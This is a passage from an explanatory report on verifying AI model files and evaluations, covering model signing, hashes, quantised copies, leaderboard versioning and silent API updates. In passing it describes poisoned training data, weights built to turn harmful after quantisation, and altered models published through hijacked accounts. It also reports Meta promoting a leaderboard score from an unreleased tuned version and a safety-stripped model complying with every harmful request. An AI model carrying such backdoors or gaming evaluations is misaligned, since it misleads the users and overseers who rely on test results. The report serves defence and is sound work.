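A company that can't risk losing a model can store its own copy of the tested files. Its servers then don't depend on the owner or on Hugging Face, and a stranger who claims the model's name can't affect them. JFrog sells a storage system for this purpose. The upload instructions in JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* include a field for the revision, which corresponds to a Git commit hash, so a company can file each copy under the commit it came from.

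A small model takes up little storage. EsperBERTo-small's weight file is 321 megabytes, so a company could keep dozens of versions on a laptop. A large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and a company that wants to be able to go back needs to keep the previous version as well as the current one. It also needs backups, because the original may no longer exist when a disk fails.

Maintaining the stored copies may cost more than the disks. When Hugging Face removes a malicious model, copies elsewhere remain, so someone has to follow security reports and delete affected files by hand. The licence must also allow the company to keep and share the model internally.

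A private copy has to include everything the model loads. A company that had copied only Kimi-Audio's main weights, and let an old version of vLLM fetch the rest, would still have received the latest version of the Whisper part. A simple check is to load the model on a test server disconnected from the internet, where any missing part causes an error. A container image can hold both the model files and the software, which also protects against changes in the libraries.

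If the person who uploads a private copy types in the commit identifier, it is only a label, and a mistake could attach it to the wrong weights. Comparing the files' SHA-256 hashes with those from the original test would catch this. The company should store the original hashes separately from the files or sign them.

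## Signing model files: the OpenSSF Model Signing standard

A company can rely on a list of hashes it made itself, but an outsider who finds the list online can't tell who wrote it or whether someone has changed it. A digital signature lets the outsider check both. The publisher computes the signature from the list with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.

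The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that works on the security of open-source software. Google (2023) called for signed models a year and a half before the foundation released version 1.0 of its signing software on 4 April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the release. The specification of the signature format followed on 25 June, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains it. People at Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer wrote both the announcement and the introduction.

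### From files to a signature

Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

1. The publisher's program hashes every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes a manifest, a list of each file's path and hash.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, often called model.sig, which the publisher uploads with the model.
5. The user's program checks that the signature fits the manifest and comes from the signer the user named. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

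A single signature covers the whole set of files. If publishers signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. The mixture of old and new parts that vLLM loaded for Kimi-Audio would have passed a file-by-file check but would fail against a manifest for either version.

The signature is in its own file, so the method works with any weight format and leaves the model unchanged. The manifest follows in-toto, a general format for signed statements about software, which can also describe how a model was built or tested.

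### Sigstore and ordinary keys

OMS works with ordinary keys. The publisher creates a private key, keeps it secret for months or years, and gives users the public key or a certificate that contains it. Signing needs no outside service, and the publisher can keep the private key in a secure hardware device. But a thief who copies the key can sign malicious models until the publisher finds out and warns users.

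With Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, the publisher doesn't have to keep a key for that long. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the signing program creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate that connects the new public key to the publisher's identity, usually an email address or the name of an automated build job. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes. The program signs the manifest and deletes the private key.

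Sigstore also records the signature in a public log whose existing entries no one can change. If a user checks the model a year later, the certificate will have expired, but the log will show that the publisher signed the model while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method as the default for models.

The log can also expose misuse of an identity. If an employee secretly signs a model in the company's name, the entry is public. Somebody still has to look for it, and securesign's *Model Transparency*, a copy of the signing software with its instructions, advises publishers to monitor the log for their own identities. The log also makes it possible to detect an attack that gives one user a different model from everybody else. Google (2025) states that the log makes such an attack impossible, but a second model signed with the same identity would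 still pass the user's check.

On 3 December 2026 Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker with a single stolen login token forge valid signatures indefinitely, instead of for ten minutes. Chainguard, a security company, had reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's developers released fixes the same day. The OMS software uses Sigstore's Python library, one of the libraries that needed a fix, so people who verify models should make sure they have the new version.

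### A model with three files

Suppose DentalAI, the invented company from the Unit 42 study, signs a toy version of toothfAIry. Each file contains one word in place of real data, so readers can check the hashes themselves.

| File | Contents | SHA-256 hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | world | 486ea462 |
| tokenizer.json | test | 9f86d081 |
| model.safetensors | hello | 2cf24dba |

DentalAI signs the manifest as releases@dentalai.example and prints that address in the manual for its products.

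An attacker then changes the weights from "hello" to "Hello". The new hash begins 185f8db3, which doesn't match the manifest, so verification fails. The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but DentalAI's signature would no longer match the manifest.

In another download, the weights and configuration match the manifest, but verification fails because the manifest also lists tokenizer.json, which is missing. An extra file, such as a malicious script next to genuine weights, should also cause a failure.

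Finally, DentalAI deletes its account and a stranger registers the name. The stranger uploads three new files, containing "foo", "bar" and "baz", writes a new manifest and signs it as stranger@mail.example. The signature is valid for the manifest and all three hashes match the files, but the signer's identity is wrong.

| What has happened | Signature fits the manifest | Files match the manifest | Result if the user expects DentalAI | Result if the user accepts any signer |
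|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |
| Somebody altered the weights | Yes | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| The tokenizer is missing | Yes | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| Somebody altered the weights and the manifest | No | Yes | Rejected | Rejected |
| A stranger replaced and signed everything | Yes | Yes | Rejected | Accepted |

A signature protects against a reclaimed name only if the user knows which signer to expect. The OMS software has no default signer, so to verify a Sigstore signature, the user has to enter the expected signer's identity and login provider.

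The user also needs a safe place to find that identity. The stranger controls the model's page and can write "signed by stranger@mail.example" on it, so a user who copies the address from there will accept the false model. IBM names the signer of its Granite models on its own website, where *Signature verification* gives the identity as Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the provider as IBM's own login service. Someone who took over IBM's Hugging Face account could not change that page.

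The stranger could also upload the files without a signature. A program that checks signatures only when it finds them would load those files, so the user has to require one. If DentalAI signed a faulty model last year and has since corrected it, an attacker who controls the download could still supply the faulty version, because its signature remains valid. A user who has also recorded the commit or hash of the corrected version would notice the substitution.

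### The case for signing

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for the leading machine learning conference ICML, that every public model should be signed. They argue that open models have serious supply-chain risks, some of which attackers have already exploited. An attacker may replace a model with malware, for example, or a developer may unknowingly train one on poisoned data.

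They consider it unrealistic to prevent every such attack, since many depend on stolen passwords or on tricking people, so they prefer to make attacks easy to detect. Their precedent is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that identify websites. A website's owner can find a false certificate in the logs, although the logs do not stop a certificate company from issuing one. Sigstore's log would make the same kind of detection possible for models.

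The paper also considers possible objections that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are changing too fast for a standard, or that checking huge files adds too much overhead. Meiklejohn and colleagues answer that the overhead of simple signing is acceptable, and that model hubs can introduce it without waiting for every software library to change. This is persuasive for publishers but less so for users, because somebody on the user's side has to choose the trusted signers and decide what happens when a check fails.

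The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, gives more attention to the user's side. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), approved on 29 September, tells users to decide whether they trust the signer's identity before they check the signature and read the claim. If the claim proves false, they should trust that signer less in future. Organisations can write these decisions into a policy that software enforces, such as a rule to load only models signed by certain companies.

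CoSAI advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before release. Users should verify the signature right after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it. The second check would catch tampering in the local cache, which an ordinary load with Hugging Face's client would miss.

The guidance is too confident in places, such as its claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. That is true only for users who require a signature from the right publisher, and even they could receive an old signed version. CoSAI is more accurate when it warns that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

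These endorsements are not independent. Mihai Maruseac of Google co-leads the OMS project, edited CoSAI's guidance and co-wrote the position paper. This doesn't weaken their technical arguments, but it makes the endorsements weak evidence of wide agreement in the industry.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA began signing models before the official release. It has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models have a badge on their pages, and users can verify them with NVIDIA's public certificate. One example is Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but proving that the weights came from Meta would require a signature or hash from Meta.

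OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), published on 23 July, describes a Google prototype on Kaggle that signed models automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Uploaders didn't have to learn a new tool, which removes a common reason for not signing. The article also lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but it describes an experiment rather than a service for all Kaggle models.

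Automatic signing can fail to protect users when an account changes hands. If Hugging Face had signed uploads automatically, Hertz's team could have used the Kokoro developer's account to publish an altered model with a valid signature from the expected account. Someone who reclaimed an account name could do the same if the certificate identified the uploader only by that name. A signature made with a separate company login or a private key would avoid this problem, unless the intruder also had access to that login or key.

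Two developers sign models that they publish on Hugging Face:

- IBM signs all versions of Granite 4.0, a family that Crouse (2025), in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, dates to 2 October 2025. The product page for the newer Granite 4.2, IBM's *Granite*, still describes the models as cryptographically signed. However, IBM's instructions for checking the signatures call the feature experimental and warn that it may change.
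- Cohere, a Canadian AI company, signs all its Command models on the site, as Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced on 30 October.

Hugging Face stores these signature files like any others but doesn't sign uploads itself. A developer with the username ralphbean noted this in an undated proposal to the OMS project, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, and added that the project hoped to work with Hugging Face on signing uploads.

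Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits with GPG, an older tool that requires them to look after their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 that found signed commits on fewer than 2% of the site's models. That figure predates OMS. It is unclear what share of models have an OMS signature in 2026, or whether the makers of the most popular open-weight families, such as Alibaba's Qwen, sign their files. IBM and Cohere sell mainly to businesses, whose security departments may ask for signatures, so their practice is not a good guide to that of other developers.

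Signing has also advanced faster than checking. In 2023 Google wanted machine learning libraries to verify models automatically on loading, and in April 2025 this was still a plan. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026), a paper on how companies deliver models to their servers, found that operators still had to set up signature checks by hand. One tool can add a check before a model starts on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. Red Hat includes the tool in a commercial product, but the tool checks only jobs that an operator has labelled.

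### Converted copies

Many people who run models on their own computers download a quantised copy, usually in GGUF format, made by somebody other than the developer. The copy has a different hash, so the developer's signature on the original files doesn't cover it. The person who made the copy can sign it, but they could also alter the model during the conversion and sign the result. One of the Mir2k models was supposedly a GGUF version of a modified Qwen model, and a signature from Alibaba on the original Qwen weights would not have exposed it.

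A user could check a copy by repeating the conversion and comparing the hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether this is possible. They describe the conversion as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the quantised file, T is the conversion and W is the full-precision weights. θ is the recipe, which sets how precisely to store each table of numbers, and C is the calibration data, used to identify the weights that matter most. M includes the tokenizer, chat template and other details. E is the environment, such as the version of the conversion program, the compiler that built it and the type of processor. Two honest people can use the same W, θ, C and M and still get different files because their environments differ.

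In August 2026 the researchers took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and left out two that had no GGUF weight file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, which was almost inevitable because the GGUF format has no field for the environment. Some of the files might still be reproducible, since the weights and calibration data were available, at least in principle, for up to 148 of the 198. Nineteen model cards named the version of llama.cpp, the usual conversion program, but none gave the compiler or processor.

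Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories with unusually good records. They succeeded with one using only the published information and standard settings. After working out two missing details, they rebuilt seven on an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs and servers, and five on an Arm processor.

One missing detail was the exact recipe. A label such as "Q4_K_M" indicates a general level of precision, but the publisher had stored some tables more precisely than the standard recipe specifies. The other was a compiler setting that determines whether the processor calculates a × b + c in one step, rounding once, or in two steps, rounding twice. This tiny difference can change the scale that the program chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers.

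In a separate test, turning off the one-step calculation produced identical files on both types of processor for the four formats. It had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the change and 10.744 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

Calibration data were harder to reproduce. The researchers recalculated one set from the same text and got slightly different values, which changed 141 of the model's 335 tables after conversion. Publishers therefore need to supply the original calibration file and its hash.

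Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever converts a model sign a manifest of all the inputs, including the environment. Other people could then repeat the conversion and expose a dishonest one. Repeating the conversion would not reveal original weights designed to become harmful only after quantisation, because an honest conversion would reproduce the harmful file exactly. A safety test of the original weights also can't replace a test of the converted copy, even after an honest conversion, because the lower precision may change some answers.

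### The cost of hashing large models

To verify a model, a computer has to read and hash every byte of it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that took up about 8.6 gigabytes in the tests, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At the slowest speed, about 330 megabytes a second, a 500-gigabyte model would take 25 minutes. SHA-256 is usually faster than this because modern processors have special instructions for it.

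The delay hardly matters to a company that restarts its servers once a month, but it matters more to one that starts extra servers whenever demand rises. An operator in a hurry may turn the check off.

Much of the delay arises because a standard hash function processes a file in order, with each step needing the result of the one before. OMS can reduce the delay by hashing pieces of a large file in parallel. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights on a graphics card (GPU) once they are in its memory. It cuts them into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at once. It then combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs and repeating this with the results until only one hash is left.

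Sentry's fastest design was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The highest figure is for GPT2-XL with SHA3, a hash function that the CPU's special instructions speed up less than SHA-256. For people who use SHA-256 now, the more relevant gains are 1.1 to 30 times on the same graphics card, across all designs and models, and up to 52 times on a data-centre GPU.

Some open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than the largest one tested with Sentry and have to be spread across many GPUs, which the experiments didn't cover. Publishers would also need to sign the Merkle tree hash, because it differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file. Sentry checks the weights in GPU memory, so the user would need another check for the chat template, tokenizer and code.

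Further training creates similar extra work for publishers, since it may change only part of a model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that publishers should be able to measure and sign just the part that changed. Sentry can record a separate hash for each layer, which would make this possible. The hashes add little data. The signed record for an image model with 932 layers was about 295 kilobytes.

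### Signed statements about how a model was built or tested

An ordinary OMS signature means only that a particular publisher vouches for files with particular hashes. CoSAI wants people to sign other claims about a model too, including how it was made and how it scored on a test.

A signed statement about a model's origins could list the training data, the code and any earlier model it started from. If researchers later found that someone had poisoned a dataset, companies could search these statements for every affected model. In 2023, Google proposed using SLSA, a specification for describing how software was built, for such statements. IBM already keeps a machine-readable record of how it made Granite, according to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*. The record is useful unsigned, but a signature would show that nobody had edited it after IBM released it.

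For developers who won't publish their training data, Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest publishing only the final hash of a Merkle tree built from it. Developers could later prove that a particular document was or wasn't in the data without revealing the rest. The proof would cover only the hashed data, so users would still have to trust that the developer trained the model on it.

A signed test result would work in much the same way. Suppose a laboratory finds that toothfAIry detects 94% of the cavities in a set of images. It signs a statement containing the score, the name of the test and the model's root hash, a single hash that represents the whole manifest. A dentist's software can then compute the root hash of its own copy of the model and check whether the result applies to that copy.

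If someone replaced the chat template, as the owner of the Mir2k models did, the root hash would change and the old test result would no longer match it. But correcting a spelling mistake in the model's description would have the same effect if the manifest included the file containing the description. Software could avoid unnecessary retests by comparing the old and new manifests file by file and requiring a new test only when a file that affects the model's behaviour has changed.

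The signature shows who reported the score and for which files, but not whether the laboratory ran the test properly or told the truth. The statement would also need to include the instructions given to the model and the software that ran it, since either can change the result.

The proposals by ralphbean describe how a company might use such statements. Its security team downloads a model, checks the publisher's signature and adds a signed approval. Its quality team runs its own tests and adds a signed result. The server runs the model only if both are present. A company could require a safety evaluation in the same way.

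In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues for keeping these statements separate from the publisher's signature. If the signature covered the file that holds them, each new test result would change that file and invalidate the signature. Keeping the statements separate also makes them easier to remove, so ralphbean proposes that companies insist on the statements they need. That works for a test the company knows about, but somebody could still delete an unfavourable result from an outside researcher without the company noticing.

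Signing more than the model files is still mostly at the planning stage. In April 2025 Google announced a group to work out how to sign model cards and evaluation results. The June specification has a place for extra information, but support for it is planned for later. CoSAI wrote in September that the OMS software aimed to support signed statements about a model's origins in future releases. Sharif has drafted a broader internet standard that would use signatures to connect training data, model files and individual answers, but it is one person's proposal and has not become a standard.

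In February 2026 Hugging Face began showing evaluation scores on model pages, and users can submit results from their own tests. The announcement doesn't mention a signature or hash of the tested files. Unless the tester also gives the commit, a reader can't tell which version of the model was tested.

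## A tested version that was not the released one: Llama 4 Maverick in 2025

In April 2025, Meta's open-weight language model Llama 4 Maverick ranked high on a popular leaderboard, but the version tested was not one the public could download. Many people assumed that the score was for the released model. Most readers will assume this if a test score comes with a model's name but no commit or hash.

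The leaderboard was LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena and now called Arena. Visitors ask a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The ranking measures preference, not safety, so a model that gave dangerous advice in a friendly tone could do well on it. But a safety test can just as easily use a version the public never receives.

### Two versions of Maverick

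Meta released Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". The score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's materials described this version as "optimized for conversationality".

LMArena calculates its scores so that the gap between two models predicts how often one will beat the other:

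P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two scores. A model with 1417 points should win about 64% of its contests against a model with 1317.

After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and added the version released on Hugging Face to the site. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) gives the released version's rank a week after the launch.

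| | Experimental version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Available to download | No | Yes |
| Rank on LMArena | 2nd, with 1417 points | 32nd on 12 April 2025 |

The fall of 30 places may exaggerate the difference, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores, as The Decoder pointed out. Style accounted for part of the difference. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoji, and it dropped from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted the scores for length and formatting. It also lost ground in a later Arena analysis, *Sentiment Control*, which adjusted for style, emoji and cheerfulness. Cheerful answers may also be better answers, so the analysis can't show exactly how many votes were due to tone.

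Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one, optimised for chat, also did well on LMArena. That explains why the version existed, but not why Meta used its score to promote a different version. Meta had disclosed the difference, though not prominently. The independent researcher Simon Willison said he had missed the disclosure and called the score "completely worthless" because nobody outside Meta could use the model that had earned it.

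Some users suspected that Meta had also trained the models on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied this and blamed the uneven quality on services that had not yet set the models up properly. Setup problems are a plausible partial explanation, because the software around a model affects its answers. Scoring rules can also change a score without any change to the model. When the testing company Artificial Analysis began accepting answers in another format, Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43 points on the company's index, and Maverick rose by one point.

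In January 2026 The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but a senior insider's account deserves some weight. If his account is right, the problem went beyond LMArena. A hash next to each score would have shown which results came from the same files.

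### LMArena's new rules

Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules, according to The Verge, and LMArena promised to update them. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, in a version from about mid-2025, limited the public leaderboard to models that people could download or use. It did not require developers to confirm that the tested and released versions were the same.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, requires the developer of a model that joins the leaderboard before its release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. The developer must also make the model publicly available within two weeks of the score. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version.

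The policy doesn't mention a hash or a commit. The developer of an open-weight model could give Arena the SHA-256 values of the files before the test, and anyone could compare them with the download on release day. If the model ran on the developer's own servers during the test, Arena would still have to trust that those files had produced the answers. Arena could avoid this by running the files itself.

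Developers can also test several unreleased versions anonymously and then choose one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta in one month before the Llama 4 release. They argued that choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, since each score includes some luck. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

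In its reply, Arena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and explained that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own site. Arena's argument about new votes is sound when the chosen version stays on the leaderboard and is the one released. It doesn't apply to a case like Maverick's, where more votes would only have measured the unreleased version more precisely.

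### What evaluation records identify

Safety results are often reported with as little detail as Maverick's score. In the same announcement, Meta reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with "Llama 4". Meta didn't specify whether "Llama 4" meant Scout, Maverick or both, and didn't give the commit it tested. Nothing suggests that Meta used an unreleased version for this test, but a reader can't rule it out from the announcement.

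Many model pages have no evaluation. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, a paper for the AI ethics conference AIES 2025, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined the models on Hugging Face as of 15 June 2024. They started with 700,072 repositories, left out those that restricted access, and kept 456,545 models that were ready for use. They then automatically scanned each model card for an evaluation and a description of risks, ignoring placeholder text such as "More information needed".

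| Group | Models | With an evaluation | With documented risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All usable models | 456,545 | 15.9% | 2.2% |
| Open-source models with known size and training data | 7,092 | 23.2% | 7.9% |
| Members of that group on the Open LLM Leaderboard | 789 | All, at least through the leaderboard | 8.7% |

The paper's abstract and introduction give the second group as 7,902 models, but its analysis covers 7,092.

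In that group, the odds that a card described risks were about 2.5 times as high if it also had an evaluation, after adjusting for factors such as the model's size and the developer's team. On the leaderboard, however, a rise of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of documented risks. Developers who compete for rank may put less effort into describing weaknesses, although a correlation can't establish that.

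These percentages probably understate what large companies do, because individuals uploaded nearly 88% of the usable models and the study excluded restricted repositories. But a filled-in section is a low standard, because Chakraborti and colleagues did not judge whether the descriptions of risk were adequate, and a developer can write one without running any safety test.

They also did not examine whether the evaluations included a commit or a hash. A card without an evaluation can't identify the tested files, so at most 15.9% of the cards identified them, but the actual share is unknown.

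A developer can't record the card's current commit on the card itself, because adding the identifier creates a new commit with a different one. The developer can instead give the identifier of the earlier commit they tested, or list the SHA-256 values of the weights, tokenizer and other files that affect the answers. Listing the SHA-256 values is better because later edits to the card don't change them.

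Leaderboards keep their records outside the model's repository and don't have this difficulty. The first edition of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran from May 2023 to June 2024, recorded the precision of the weights in each test. A model could have results from several attempts, in which case anyone who quotes its score needs to say which result they mean. Arena's policy doesn't require the commit of an open-weight model to be published.

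Some researchers already record the version. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, list the Maverick model they used as meta-llama/Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct-FP8@94125d2b. The name gives the account, the model and the reduced precision (FP8), followed after the @ by the first eight digits of the commit identifier. Eight digits are enough to find the commit unless the repository's owner deliberately creates another with the same first eight, so recording all 40 would be safer. Their paper is about detecting AI-assisted writing, but a safety laboratory could use the same format just as easily.

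Without this detail, even careful readers can attach a result to the wrong model. *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a 2026 paper on leaderboards that use AI models as judges, compares its results with earlier evidence about Qwen3-235B. It notes that Alibaba's technical report covers the original Qwen3-235B-A22B, while the paper tested a later version, Instruct-2507. Shortening both names to "Qwen3-235B" would have hidden this difference.

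### Compressed, retrained and re-uploaded copies

Even a complete record of the tested files leaves out the copies that many people run. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, the official results on Meta's model cards are for weights in bf16, a format that uses two bytes per number. Maverick's roughly 400 billion numbers take up about 800 gigabytes in this format. Meta advertised that the model could run on a single Nvidia H100 server, but the server's eight graphics cards have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, too little for the bf16 weights. The FP8 copy uses one byte per number and fits, at about 400 gigabytes, so a company with one such server would run a copy that the official results don't cover.

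The gap is wider with Scout. Meta promoted it as small enough for a single H100 card, but it fits only with its weights compressed to four bits each. Its 109 billion parameters take up 218 gigabytes in bf16 and about 55 at four bits.

Compression rounds the model's numbers, which barely changes most answers. A refusal can be more sensitive because it may depend on one close choice near the start of the answer. Suppose the original model gives "Sorry" a 51% chance as the first word and "Sure" 49%, and the software always picks the likelier word. A tiny rounding error could reverse the order, and the rest of the answer would follow from "Sure". If this happened with only a few harmful requests, an average measure of quality such as perplexity would hardly change. Rounding errors can also make the model refuse more often. To detect either change, a tester has to give the same harmful and harmless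 requests to the original and compressed models and compare the answers.

Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, usually changes behaviour more than compression does. Developers usually wait until late in a model's training to teach it to refuse harmful requests. If a company then trains the model on thousands of ordinary customer questions, every example rewards a helpful answer rather than a refusal, so the model may refuse less often even though nobody intended that. Maverick's two ranks show roughly how far versions of one model can differ, although they measure people's preferences and not safety. When somebody deliberately removes the refusals, the original safety result can become worthless. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests, a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

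If a re-uploaded copy has the same hash as the original model, the original test result also applies to the copy. For a compressed or fine-tuned copy, the user first needs to know which model it comes from. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's origins further back than its immediate parent. These percentages are rough, because only about one in 14 of the invited publishers and one in 19 of the invited users took part.

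Checking only a copy's parent model is often not enough. If someone fine-tunes Maverick and another person compresses the result, the compressed copy's parent is the fine-tuned model, but Meta's test results are for Maverick itself. Either change could have affected the copy's refusals. Respondents to the survey also complained of undocumented base models. A user with a copy derived from one may have no earlier safety result to start from, and would then have to test the copy as a new model.

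## Safety evaluations of models served by API: the Silent Updates Scorecard

A user who downloads Maverick can hash the files and compare the results with someone else's record, but this isn't possible for a model reached through an API (application programming interface), because the model stays on the provider's servers. The user's program sends a model name and some text, and receives an answer. The provider can replace the model or change other parts of the system without sending the user any new files.

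*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders can connect a published safety evaluation to the model that a provider serves. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects the system's behaviour and that the provider doesn't publicly disclose.

### Aliases and snapshots

Hosted models have two kinds of name. The provider can point an alias, such as gpt-5, to a newer version at any time. A snapshot identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one fixed version. An alias works much like the "main" branch on Hugging Face, and requesting a snapshot is the nearest equivalent to pinning a commit.

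A snapshot name is a weaker guarantee than a Git commit identifier, because Git computes the identifier from the files, while the provider chooses the name. If the provider altered the model, the API would still return the same name. Abraham and Bucknall don't accuse any company of doing this, but users have to trust that the provider hasn't.

Aliases and snapshots are also hard to tell apart by name. Beginning with its Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic has given fixed snapshots undated names. Even Abraham and Bucknall's paper treats claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias in one passage and describes Anthropic's undated names from that generation as fixed in another.

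### What the providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models by API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, which are services that run models from several developers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations, plus four that apply only to hosts. The researchers used only public evidence, including documentation, terms of service, archived web pages and ordinary API responses. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23.

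| Practice | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Documents a name that users can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
| Permits independent benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 |
| Names the tested snapshot in its safety evaluation | 1, in part |
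| Lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |
| Ties its usage policy to particular model versions | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, often at length, but the published results lack the information needed to connect them to the served model.

Anthropic earned the partial mark. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the developer's report on the model's tests and safeguards), it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a danger, but that score may not come from the model customers use.

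The individual rows are more informative than the totals. Cohere earned 22 of the 35 points that applied to it, a slightly larger share than OpenAI's 23 of 37, but Cohere's terms restrict the outside testing that could confirm its claims. The hosts' totals are even less informative, since six of the seven hosts scored three out of four.

One researcher scored all the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. The co-author didn't score the companies independently, so we don't know how often two scorers would have agreed. The zeros are probably the most reliable results, because the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting them. Meta's low score is less certain, because its API was partly behind a waiting list during the study.

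A low score isn't evidence of misconduct either. A company may keep exact internal records of what it tested and what it serves, and the scorecard would not reflect them. The study also excludes downloadable models that have no API.

### Ten models called deepseek-chat

A test of a hosted model can quickly go out of date. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten releases under the alias deepseek-chat between May 2024 and December 2025.

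| Date of release | Model behind deepseek-chat | Days until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | 42 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 69 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 96 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 16 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 88 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 150 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 32 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 7 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 63 |
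| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 144 |

Suppose a laboratory tested deepseek-chat on 21 September 2025 and ran the same code again on 30 September. It would have tested V3.1 the first time and V3.2-Exp the second, and missed V3.1-Terminus, which was served in between.

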